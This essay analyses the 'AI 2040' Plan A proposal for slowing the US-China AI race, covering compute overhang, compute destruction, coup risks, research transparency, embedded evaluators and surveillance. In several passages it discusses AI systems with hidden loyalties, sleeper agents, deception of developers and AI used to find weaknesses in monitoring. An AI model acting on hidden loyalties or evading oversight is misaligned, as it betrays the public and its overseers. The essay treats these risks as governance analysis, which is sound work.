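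A war over Taiwan could end the deal at once. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic ending, in which nobody lies or hides chips. Several years in, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and America elects a president who is enthusiastic about AI. American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely, and the president lets them start. China, Russia and the Europeans read the evidence and are neither convinced nor terrified, and the slowdown ends.

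The rules could also fail even if everyone follows them. In another comment on the launch post, a reader imagines an Indian company publishing a paper on making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter and that the paper omits important details. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined over an unrelated concern about a data centre harming fish. By the time the regulator has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other leaders over a test score. The reader doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way.

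This is a convincing picture of how a regulator might fail even if nobody behaves badly. Inspectors can count chips, but someone has to judge whether each algorithm is dangerous, and there would be thousands of them. Kokotajlo fears mistaken approvals more than any other failure of the plan. He hopes publication will help, because rival companies will have the expertise and the motive to point out the danger.

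### More chips, faster race

If the deal collapses, companies will resume the race with all the chips built since 2029, which might give them 10 or 100 times as much compute. Researchers call this an overhang, meaning unused potential that someone could suddenly put to use. In Kokotajlo's example, a project that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

Tom Davidson objects that this overhang could make Plan A worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Forethought, a research organisation, sets out his objection in detail. The figures below come from applying the team's rule about speed to the growth of compute in the scenario.

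| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 times | 1 times | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

The last row is hard to take literally, because the team's rule probably doesn't hold over a ten-thousandfold increase and a company still needs time to train each new model. But even if the true speed-up by 2040 were a tenth as large, a year's progress would take about six days.

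Under Plan A, knowledge of dangerous algorithms accumulates along with chips. Companies publish their algorithms, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A company that broke the rules could use all the forbidden ones at once. Many more companies and countries would be able to do this than in 2029, and each would have reason to fear that another was about to start.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. For someone who thinks a race now is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster race later is hardly worse. Someone else might put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and think that a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether. On that view, the deal could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that a slowdown which ignores the overhang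 could easily be more dangerous than no slowdown.

### Destroying the new data centres

The team's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing capacity built since the deal was made. Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do this and would use both.

One option is to put a switch in every new chip. American chips would regularly need a new code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's new data centres by withholding the code. This would be quick and bloodless, but politicians might reasonably suspect that someone had found a way around it.

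The other approach is to build the data centres where the rival can easily reach them. America would put its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could take over the American sites and American troops the Chinese ones, and the staff at each would wreck the chips before leaving. Neither side would have to risk a world war by firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington or Beijing.

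The data centres would be built in countries next to the rival so that the rival could easily destroy them. If they were farther away, their owner might be able to defend them, and the two armies might fight over them. Or the rival might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. One reader objected that Mongolia's whole power grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, and that a single large training run had used about half that much. The team replied that companies would have to build new power stations for AI anyway, and could build them in Mongolia. Kokotajlo isn't committed to either country. He expects some government to accept in return for money, access and influence. The host would have influence because it could also threaten to destroy the data centres on its land.

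Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips that the other couldn't touch, in proportion to what it had before the deal. According to Forethought, in 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's active compute and China 20 per cent, but the United States would hold 80 per cent of the reserves and China 8 per cent. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, the United States would go from less than twice as much compute as China to ten times as much. This should make it easier to win support for the deal in Washington. It also means that an American president who regretted the deal might not mind the destruction very much, while a Chinese leader would have a strong reason to avoid it.

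### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The threat works only if each government notices a violation in time, can destroy the chips before the violator protects them, and is willing to do so. An intelligence explosion in 2033 might take two weeks, so three days of deliberation could use up about a fifth of that time. The violator could use the delay to copy its new model somewhere safe or send troops to defend the data centres.

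Plan A makes cheating easier to notice by publishing logs from research data centres online as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can all watch. With monthly audits, a company would go unwatched for a month after each visit. Forethought doubts that live publication would be reliable enough, because a cheat with millions of expert-level AI systems could use them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so it proposes that developers everywhere train their systems to refuse that kind of work.

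Willingness to enforce the deal is the harder problem, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading here. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first. Under Plan A, the government that strikes first is the one enforcing the deal. If China caught America cheating and destroyed American data centres, America would destroy Chinese ones, so fear of retaliation discourages China from enforcing the deal.

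Suppose a government considers losing the race as bad as losing its whole economy, and believes that destroying the chips would prevent it. If the new data centres support 5 per cent of the economy, the government should destroy the chips whenever it puts the chance of losing the race above 5 per cent, but if they support 80 per cent, the chance would have to be above 80 per cent. A government that considers extinction far worse than economic ruin would act at a much lower probability, but its threshold would still be 16 times higher in the second case. The threat to destroy the chips therefore becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI, at the same time as the overhang grows.

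Forethought argues that, besides data centres, the two governments would have to destroy the new chip factories and the robots that could quickly build more. Together, these might by then make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be. A government that could destroy its rival's chips with little loss to itself might threaten to do so in a tariff dispute. He wants governments to destroy chips only as a last resort, to prevent something worse. He reasons that if the other governments decide against it, they must believe that the new AI is probably safe and won't be used to conquer them. He admits that they might be wrong, but they would have had years to study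 the problem, which is more time than they have now.

This reply works only if governments hold back because the danger is small. They might also hold back because the consequences of acting would be unbearable, or because half the cabinet doesn't believe the intelligence reports. In those cases, their hesitation is very weak evidence about whether the AI is safe.

Forethought suggests leaving the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres if they detected a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy with nobody able to stop it. Few governments would accept that risk before alignment was solved.

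The arrangement gets harder to manage when more countries catch up. If Europe had its own frontier companies, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and some within America's. America could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might be working with Europe.

### Deterrence without a treaty

The idea is closely related to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Countries would deter one another from racing by threatening to sabotage any AI project that endangers them. They might secretly spoil a training run or physically attack a data centre. Zvi Mowshowitz calls compute destruction "a version of MAIM". Hendrycks complained under the launch post that the scenario hadn't credited MAIM,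 and the team apologised and promised a footnote.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* separates the prediction in MAIM from the recommendation. The prediction is that no great power would let a rival gain a permanent advantage, so sabotage will happen anyway. The recommendation is that governments should prepare for sabotage openly, because the threat of it would slow every country down and stop any one of them from winning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics and argue that the right stabilising measures are essential to it.

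MAIM doesn't need a treaty, which is its great advantage over Plan A. But critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that it would be stable. Three common complaints about MAIM are worth checking against the AI 2040 version.

No event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion marks the point when an AI project becomes an intolerable threat. Plan A has this problem too, since no global regulator decides which projects to allow, and Kokotajlo accepts that a project's danger may be ambiguous. He would leave all but the most frightening cases to ordinary diplomacy. If a Chinese company developed an AI that learned on the job and made existing safety techniques ineffective, the United States might protest, impose tariffs or keep China out of the Olympics. It would respond more strongly to more frightening projects. Countries usually handle disputes this way,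 but it leaves each side guessing how far it can go, and a wrong guess could lead to both losing their data centres.

Under MAIM, a country may attack a data centre on a nuclear power's own soil, which risks escalation. Plan A reduces this risk considerably, because both governments agree in advance to put the data centres elsewhere and to let the other side reach them. The risk returns if a government sends troops to defend its sites, or if its rival decides that it also has to destroy factories on that government's own soil.

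A country can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Plan A largely solves this problem for declared data centres, which inspectors visit, but not for covert projects. The rival has no switch to turn off undeclared chips, and a covert data centre won't be in a third country such as Mongolia. Compute destruction could even give a covert project an advantage, if both sides destroyed their declared data centres and the hidden one kept running.

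The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds a more basic objection, that deterrence fails when the winner takes everything. Each side races even if the danger is high, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Under Plan A, a government that broke the deal would expect to lose most of its chips before it won, which should make racing less tempting. A rival that expected permanent defeat would also have strong reason to destroy those chips. But both points depend on the rival acting quickly, because once the cheat has copied a much better model to its protected reserve, destroying the rest of its chips may no longer change who wins.

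### Building fewer chips in the first place

Governments could avoid much of this by not creating the overhang. Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If that deal collapsed, companies could start building again, but construction takes years. The main drawback, according to Forethought, is that improving AI through new algorithms is probably less safe than adding chips. Algorithms also spread more easily to covert projects. To limit that spread, Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, or that run badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

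Kokotajlo would be happy with this version but slightly prefers his own, partly because governments can't eliminate an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. He also suspects that new designs are more dangerous than larger copies of existing ones, because the techniques that keep AI safe can fail on them. Spare chips also make it practical to use safer models that need more compute. If a model that reasons in readable English needs ten times as much compute as one that doesn't, companies with plenty of chips can supply the extra compute within a year or two.

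The best argument for Davidson's version is that governments could change course later. If they start with algorithms and find the new designs too hard to understand, they can allow more chips. But if they start with chips and discover that nobody would really destroy them, they will have to persuade companies to give up some of the world's most valuable property.

Davidson's version would also change what happens to China if the deal fails. Under Plan A, China gets the published algorithms and nearly catches up in compute. If the two sides then race without destroying anything, China's strength in manufacturing might let it win. Forethought fears that a Chinese win would produce a single global dictator, but still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

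Another reader of the launch post would go further and destroy the chip factories and their equipment at the start of the deal. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the deal collapsed. Even if a covert project succeeded, there would be few chips and robots for it to take over. One of the scenario's writers thinks this is plausibly as good as Plan A or better. His main worry is that with public research stopped, 100,000 hidden chips could become a real advantage by 2040, whereas under Plan A they would hardly matter.

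## Keeping control of AI out of a few hands

Even if the United States and China keep to the deal in *AI 2040*, a president, a general or a chief executive could still use AI to take power at home. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person or a small group might do it, even in an established democracy.

### How a few people could take power

Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, and he can fall if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

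AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and workers who could refuse to cooperate. A leader whose robot soldiers obeyed only him wouldn't have to persuade anyone to fire on a crowd, and a general strike would achieve little if AI did most of the work. He wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because coup plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

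Such obedience could come about openly and almost by accident. In one of Forethought's examples, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy AI-controlled robots. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

Loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled military drones, and no other person would have to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although Forethought considered AI deception in 2025 still basic and easy to discover.

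A small group could take power without any AI in the army if it alone had the best models. It could use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign that gradually removes the checks on a president. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI had sped up research, the same delay would leave everyone else much further behind. The leader can then widen its lead by spending its profits on more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for rules that hold them back.

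Forethought's case rests on arguments and hypothetical examples, since nobody has attempted a coup with AI this advanced. Many of the examples also assume that armies give AI control of their weapons, which they may be slow to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the report, so its agreement with *AI 2040* isn't independent support. But the argument about soldiers is hard to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on alignment failing, because AI that obeys more reliably is more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

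Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or to plant hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would search the models, their training data and the code for such loyalties, and security rules would apply even to the most senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers, make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI companies into one national project unless other dangers require it.

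A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many of the people who could seize power might be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a contract with an AI company by itself, though it could put a lot of pressure on the company to agree.

### Many companies at the same level

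The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leading AI companies. This would largely prevent a small group from having exclusive access to the best AI, and would stop one company's lead from growing. Customers who distrusted one company's chatbot could switch to another, and governments could use one company's AI to watch another's.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this isn't enough, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" might form an oligarchy. A president whose robots obey him also doesn't need better AI than the rest of the world to overpower his own citizens. Equally good robots owned by a company in another country would do little to help them. Citizens might at least learn the truth about what is happening from foreign AI, unless their government blocks it.

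Having several military suppliers helps more directly, but how much it helps depends on what their systems do in a crisis. Suppose three companies each supply a third of a country's military robots, and the president has corrupted one of the companies. The other two-thirds of the robots could stop him from seizing power. But if their makers trained them to wait for orders, and those orders come from the president, the third he controls may be enough for him to succeed.

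### Publishing how models are trained

The AI 2040 team relies on total research transparency to prevent secret loyalties. Companies would publish nearly everything that happens in their research data centres, including code, experiments and the written reasoning of the AI systems that work there. Anyone could rent compute in these data centres and run experiments on a half-trained model, or ask an AI system to search the records and write a report. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret.

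Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredient list on food. A label doesn't guarantee that the food is healthy, but without one, shoppers have only the maker's word. If a researcher found that Anthropic's Claude was biased towards Anthropic, outsiders could examine the training to see whether the company had put the bias there deliberately, though sometimes the answer would be unclear.

The unpublished training data is a weakness, because a company could use it to hide a secret loyalty. The team expects American and Chinese monitors to track every step of training, so that secrets would stay hidden only if the two governments colluded, though a company might also find a trick that both sets of monitors missed. Publishing records would still make a secret loyalty much riskier to attempt, since whoever planted it couldn't predict which records outsiders would check.

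### Income, advice and privacy

*AI 2040* includes several smaller measures to help citizens keep some power after most lose their jobs. Kokotajlo worries that governments will have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". The citizens' dividend, funded by selling growth permits, spreads wealth more widely, and the cap on growth stops a few companies from growing even faster.

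Citizens would still depend on the government for the money. Forethought points to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes tend to become less accountable to their citizens. A government that depended on fees from AI companies would be in a similar position, and a president could threaten to stop paying his opponents. The dividend therefore protects people much better from poverty than from a bad government. An independent fund with a fixed formula would help if the courts could still enforce it.

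Kokotajlo also wants everyone to have an honest AI adviser that is good at forecasting. A voter could ask it whether a new emergency law would make it easier to postpone an election. Such advisers would make propaganda from a leader with powerful AI less effective, and publishing how they are trained would help people choose honest ones. But many people might prefer an adviser that agrees with them, and even the best advice is of limited use once a government can ignore elections.

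The United States and China could limit propaganda by agreeing not to train AI to be extremely persuasive, or by agreeing to make models refuse to help with political advertisements. Someone would have to decide what counts as persuasion rather than explanation, and an incumbent could abuse that power by treating criticism as persuasion. The team leaves most of these rules for governments to negotiate once the main deal is in place.

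Privacy-preserving audits, like those proposed for checking AI companies, would also limit what governments can do with personal data. The data would stay with its owner, and the government's AI agent would answer one specific question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist, then delete itself. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked whether a would-be dictator might find a way around the protections. Kokotajlo answered that governments already collect a lot of data, and that he wants to restrict how they use it, not let them collect more.

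That is a fair answer to the worry about collection, but the audits protect people only if the questions put to the agent are legitimate. An agent that can find out whether a person is a terrorist can probably also find out whether they plan to join a protest. Judges would have to approve the questions, and the president would have to obey the judges.

Lie detectors could have similarly mixed effects. In the scenario, voters press politicians to answer questions under a reliable lie detector. But leaders could use lie detectors to find and dismiss potential whistleblowers. Kokotajlo would let many companies in many countries develop the technology, because under a ban, a secret military project might be the only one developing it.

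### A president's secret order

Suppose a president orders the companies that supply the government's AI to make the AI obey him in a constitutional crisis, and forbids them to tell anyone. Today, a few executives and engineers would know, and the public would find out only if one of them leaked the order. Requiring the companies to disclose their work to the government wouldn't solve this, because the officials who saw it might work for the president.

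Under total research transparency, the engineers would have to train this obedience into the model in public. They might write thousands of examples in which the model follows the president after a court has ruled against him. Rival companies, journalists, members of Congress and Chinese officials could find them in the records. The companies would know this in advance, so they would have a good reason to refuse, and the president might never give the order.

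He could still try to get what he wants by asking for something vaguer, such as a model that treats the commander-in-chief's orders as lawful unless they are clearly illegal. This sounds like ordinary military discipline, and experts who read the published rule would probably disagree about whether it was dangerous. He could also leave the training alone and put the instruction in the government's private messages to the model, which outsiders couldn't read. A well-trained model might refuse, but its makers would need to have tested it on something similar.

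He could even do it openly. In another of Forethought's examples, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal checks that they obey the law. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it.

Transparency gives other people the information they need to stop him, but they still have to act on it. The companies could refuse to cooperate, Congress could withhold money or impeach him, and a court could declare the order illegal. These decisions matter only if the people or machines with weapons obey them, so they have to come before AI has replaced too many soldiers. After that, much would depend on how the companies had trained the robots and who else could command them. Forethought suggests dividing command among many officers or requiring several people to approve an order. It also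 suggests fitting the robots with remote off-switches that don't rely on the AI's own judgement.

Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, and he said he didn't think so. He thinks transparency and a large number of comparable companies are the most important things to get right first. He claims that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than after a race, but not that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

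### What publication would cost

Ajeya Cotra of METR supports total research transparency because of her experience working without it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk. Cotra says this left no room for open questions, such as a request to describe the whole training process in detail. A friend of hers compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

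For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the companies' answers. When METR could talk to other experts, those experts raised many points that the group hadn't considered. If companies published everything, outsiders wouldn't have to guess what would turn out to matter. Governments could also write simpler rules, because anyone could see when a company was violating the spirit of the rules. Cotra's argument for full publication deserves some weight because it would make her own organisation's work less necessary. She nevertheless thinks governments will probably have to settle for auditors.

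The companies' most obvious objection is that they would lose their trade secrets. Their better algorithms cost a lot to develop and are a large part of what protects them from competitors. AI 2040 considers this loss partly an advantage. Today, if a company moves to a design whose reasoning people can't read, its rivals have to consider doing the same. If rivals could copy any advance immediately, no company would gain much by making its models harder to monitor.

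Security is a better objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. Anthropic also told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". During a race, this is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a faster method might speed up every competitor. The reason is weaker under Plan A, where governments limit the pace, although covert projects would still benefit from published methods.

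Secrecy might not protect as much as companies hope. The AI 2040 team guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. If researchers and auditors worked behind a security barrier and published only redacted reports, the team guesses that 47 per cent would still leak, because researchers would remember the ideas when they went home. On these very rough figures, this secrecy would stop a further fifth of the progress from leaking, but it would also prevent much of the public scrutiny.

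Full publication might also discourage some safety research, because a company that had to publish all its embarrassing results might run fewer of the tests that produce them. Anyone could run the missing tests in the research data centres, but only if they thought of them and could afford the compute.

### Auditors instead of publication

If governments can't get full publication, Kokotajlo would be very happy with several independent auditors who can check a company's answers against its raw records. The public would have to trust that neither the company nor the government had corrupted the auditors. The auditors' job would also be harder than the public's would be under full publication, because they couldn't discuss what they saw with outside experts.

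In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by October six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and internal tools at Anthropic. The company can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive findings.

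In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower arrangements than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
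| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | Public reports, including on the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

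Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to it.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that auditors can tell the public something useful. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, compute and the use of AI. It also disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might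 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public learned much less about the evidence. In the spring assessment, METR found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few things it noted in the report. In November, METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The two exercises had different subjects, so the comparison is loose. But evaluators with deeper access will see more of what a company wants to keep secret, and the public may not learn much more.

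Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's AI, and its published disagreement is some evidence of independence. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, whereas METR needs Anthropic's continued permission and can't order the company to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

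The evaluators have also mostly described work on how fast AI is improving and whether it deceives its developers. A team might easily miss a model that faithfully obeys a secret order from its developers' boss unless the team is looking for one. Forethought says auditors looking for such a model should ideally have the training data, the code and a detailed history of every change to the code.

If METR's team came across the president's order at Anthropic, the company could require them to redact it. Under the terms of the autumn study, METR could still tell the public that Anthropic had removed something important to METR's conclusions, but perhaps not what it was. Congress might then have to find out, with a subpoena if necessary.

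## Whether ending the race would itself concentrate power

To end the AI race, governments need to use authority they don't use today over chips, data centres and research. Some critics of *AI 2040* fear that authority more than they fear the race. Others worry that Plan A would spread power too widely, because it helps dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and any of them could then break the deal or build something dangerous.

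### The restrictions in dispute

Supporters and critics describe Plan A's rules very differently. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, lists the main rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

| Restriction | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| Factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them must register and accept inspections; buyers need permission to resell | From the start of the deal, which is 2029 in the story |
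| Data centres that train AI must publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they run | From the start, as far as the technology allows |
| The United States and China can each halt the chips remotely | When the technology is ready, with cruder switches until then |
| Companies may not train new open-weight models | After 2030 |
| Makers of phones and computers must buy permits under a cap, or redesign their chips so that they can't train AI | Only if production is heading for about twice its current level |

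The open-weight ban doesn't cover existing models, and nobody would search people's computers for them. Phones and laptops are exempt at first because they are so poorly suited to training frontier models. The team estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. At current growth rates, consumer devices would reach the trigger for regulation in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

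Alexander's list leaves out the limits on private use. Under "zero data retention", an AI company keeps no record of what its customers ask. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would allow this guarantee on the equivalent of at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on 100 million. Up to 100 billion could run with neither. If companies used every allowance, the weaker guarantee would cover about a thousandth of the total.

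### The case that the plan is authoritarian

In comments quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A has "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He is presumably referring to the ban on publishing weights and the monitoring of data centres. He would prefer third-party audits and a society in which companies and governments check one another. He would change his mind if there were evidence of a fast takeoff and of AI that might plausibly turn against people.

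Séb Krier of Google DeepMind worries more about what officials would do with the equipment. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his argument that states have enabled past horrors more often than businesses have. On this view, moving power from AI companies to the state would only change who holds it. Krier also says the plan's inspectors are meant to catch countries that break the deal and would do little to stop a government from abusing what it sees.

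He is right about the historical record, though few companies have had the means to compete with states in this respect. The East India Company had its own army, and its record counts against rule by companies.

Alexander replies that governments already regulate addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database. Doctors and patients find this extremely annoying, but it hasn't created a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from the middle to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and raise chip prices by a few per cent. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly made chipmakers check who their customers are, and prove that those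 customers check their own customers too.

This is a good answer to people who imagine officials inspecting their laptops, but a weaker one to Krier, because the economy doesn't depend on Xanax. Once most businesses depend on AI, a government that can halt the chips has power over almost everyone, even if it never enters a home.

The AI Futures Project says the American government already has most of this power. A president can take over a company's work through the Defense Production Act, or ruin its business by using export controls to block a model's release. On this view, the network taps in data centres would mainly let the public and foreign governments see what American officials can already see.

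But a president who tries such things today uses up political capital and may lose in court, as a commenter under the reply pointed out. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches without the approval of Congress or the courts. Plan A would make some of these powers routine.

The difference matters most for private conversations. Alexander points out that AI companies already watch some of them. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's account, and the company decided not to. He thinks Plan A's zero data retention is the only likely way to end this kind of monitoring. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that the taps would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people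 ask an AI. At present, an official with a bad reason for wanting someone's conversations has to lie to the company that holds them, but a tap might let the official read them without asking anyone.

The essay also points out that the plan has elaborate arrangements to keep each country in the deal, but nothing similar to make either government respect its citizens' privacy. China has a strong reason to insist that America keep its research open, and could threaten American chips if America didn't, but it has little reason to care whether American officials read Americans' conversations.

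Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models but leave out the rule that makes companies publish their research. A commenter on the essay thinks nearly every plan has this problem, because any plan that handles AI safely and spreads power has a similar version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and those people will always prefer that version. The commenter thinks only a full shutdown avoids this problem.

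"Always" is too strong, because the people carrying out Plan A wouldn't all want the same thing. Congress might want to limit the president, and each government would want to limit the other. One of the scenario's authors answered that concentration is a matter of degree, and that power shared among several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single dictator. This is true, but if officials in Washington and Beijing agreed to watch each other's research and keep it from everyone else, neither government would have much reason to object.

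The authors rely mainly on a comparison with the alternatives. They expect surveillance to be worse if the race continues, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how companies train it. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, one of them said the plan would still work tolerably without the open-weight ban and with far more private use. When asked, the essay's writer called the chance of people still running open models at home throughout an intelligence explosion "pretty low", but saw no reason to stop fighting for them. The two sides largely agree about the likely future of open models, but disagree about whether a plan should accept it in advance.

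Mowshowitz makes the same kind of comparison. He thinks Naam measures Plan A against a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong, and that Naam offers no alternative that would work given the AI in the scenario. He also considers registering chips mild compared with what free countries did during Covid, when governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home. But he grants that the plan raises obvious dangers from a larger, more centralized government. Covid is an awkward precedent, since most of those restrictions lasted a few years at most, while Plan A's would have to last for at least a decade.

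*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* warns that severe controls on AI carry catastrophic risks of their own, which grow with the severity of the controls, but it accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers. By that standard, the remote switch needs a much better defence than the chip register, which is easy to defend.

### What spreading AI adds to the danger

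If Plan A works as intended, many more people will be able to ruin it. The team predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, spread across three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Countries that aren't superpowers get a share of compute in return for joining.

Suppose each company at the frontier has an independent 2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, perhaps by breaking the rules or letting terrorists misuse a model. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 2 per cent with one company and about 22 per cent (1 − 0.98¹²) with twelve.

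The risks wouldn't really be independent, because the companies would copy one another's published methods. Rivals might notice a mistake that a lone company would miss, which lowers the total risk. But if they all copied a method with a hidden flaw, they could all have the same problem at once, and customers couldn't escape it by switching. Diplomacy also gets harder with more governments, because the number of relationships to manage rises from one between two governments to ten among five.

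Plan A relies on control of compute to contain these dangers. Published research is little use without many chips, and nearly all of those are in monitored data centres. The plan bans open weights because they would get around this control, since removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a new model. The governments in the scenario also want publicly released models to be bad at AI research, so that customers can't use them to start an intelligence explosion.

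The ban has drawbacks even for people who never download a model. A medium-sized company can run open weights on its own servers, where no AI provider sees its data. Defenders of open models compare them to strong encryption. If enough ordinary people use encryption, the police can't treat its use as suspicious, and anyone who later needs privacy can switch to it.

The plan may also limit what outside researchers can learn. The AI Futures Project argues that outsiders can learn more from training code and data than from weights, which are mostly unreadable numbers. A commenter who went through the available auditing techniques would rather have the weights, at least today, because more of the techniques require them. The team member who replied had the opposite intuition but admitted that the post was misleading on this point. Outsiders would get nearly all the code, but most of the training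 data would stay in a database that only AI auditors could search in full.

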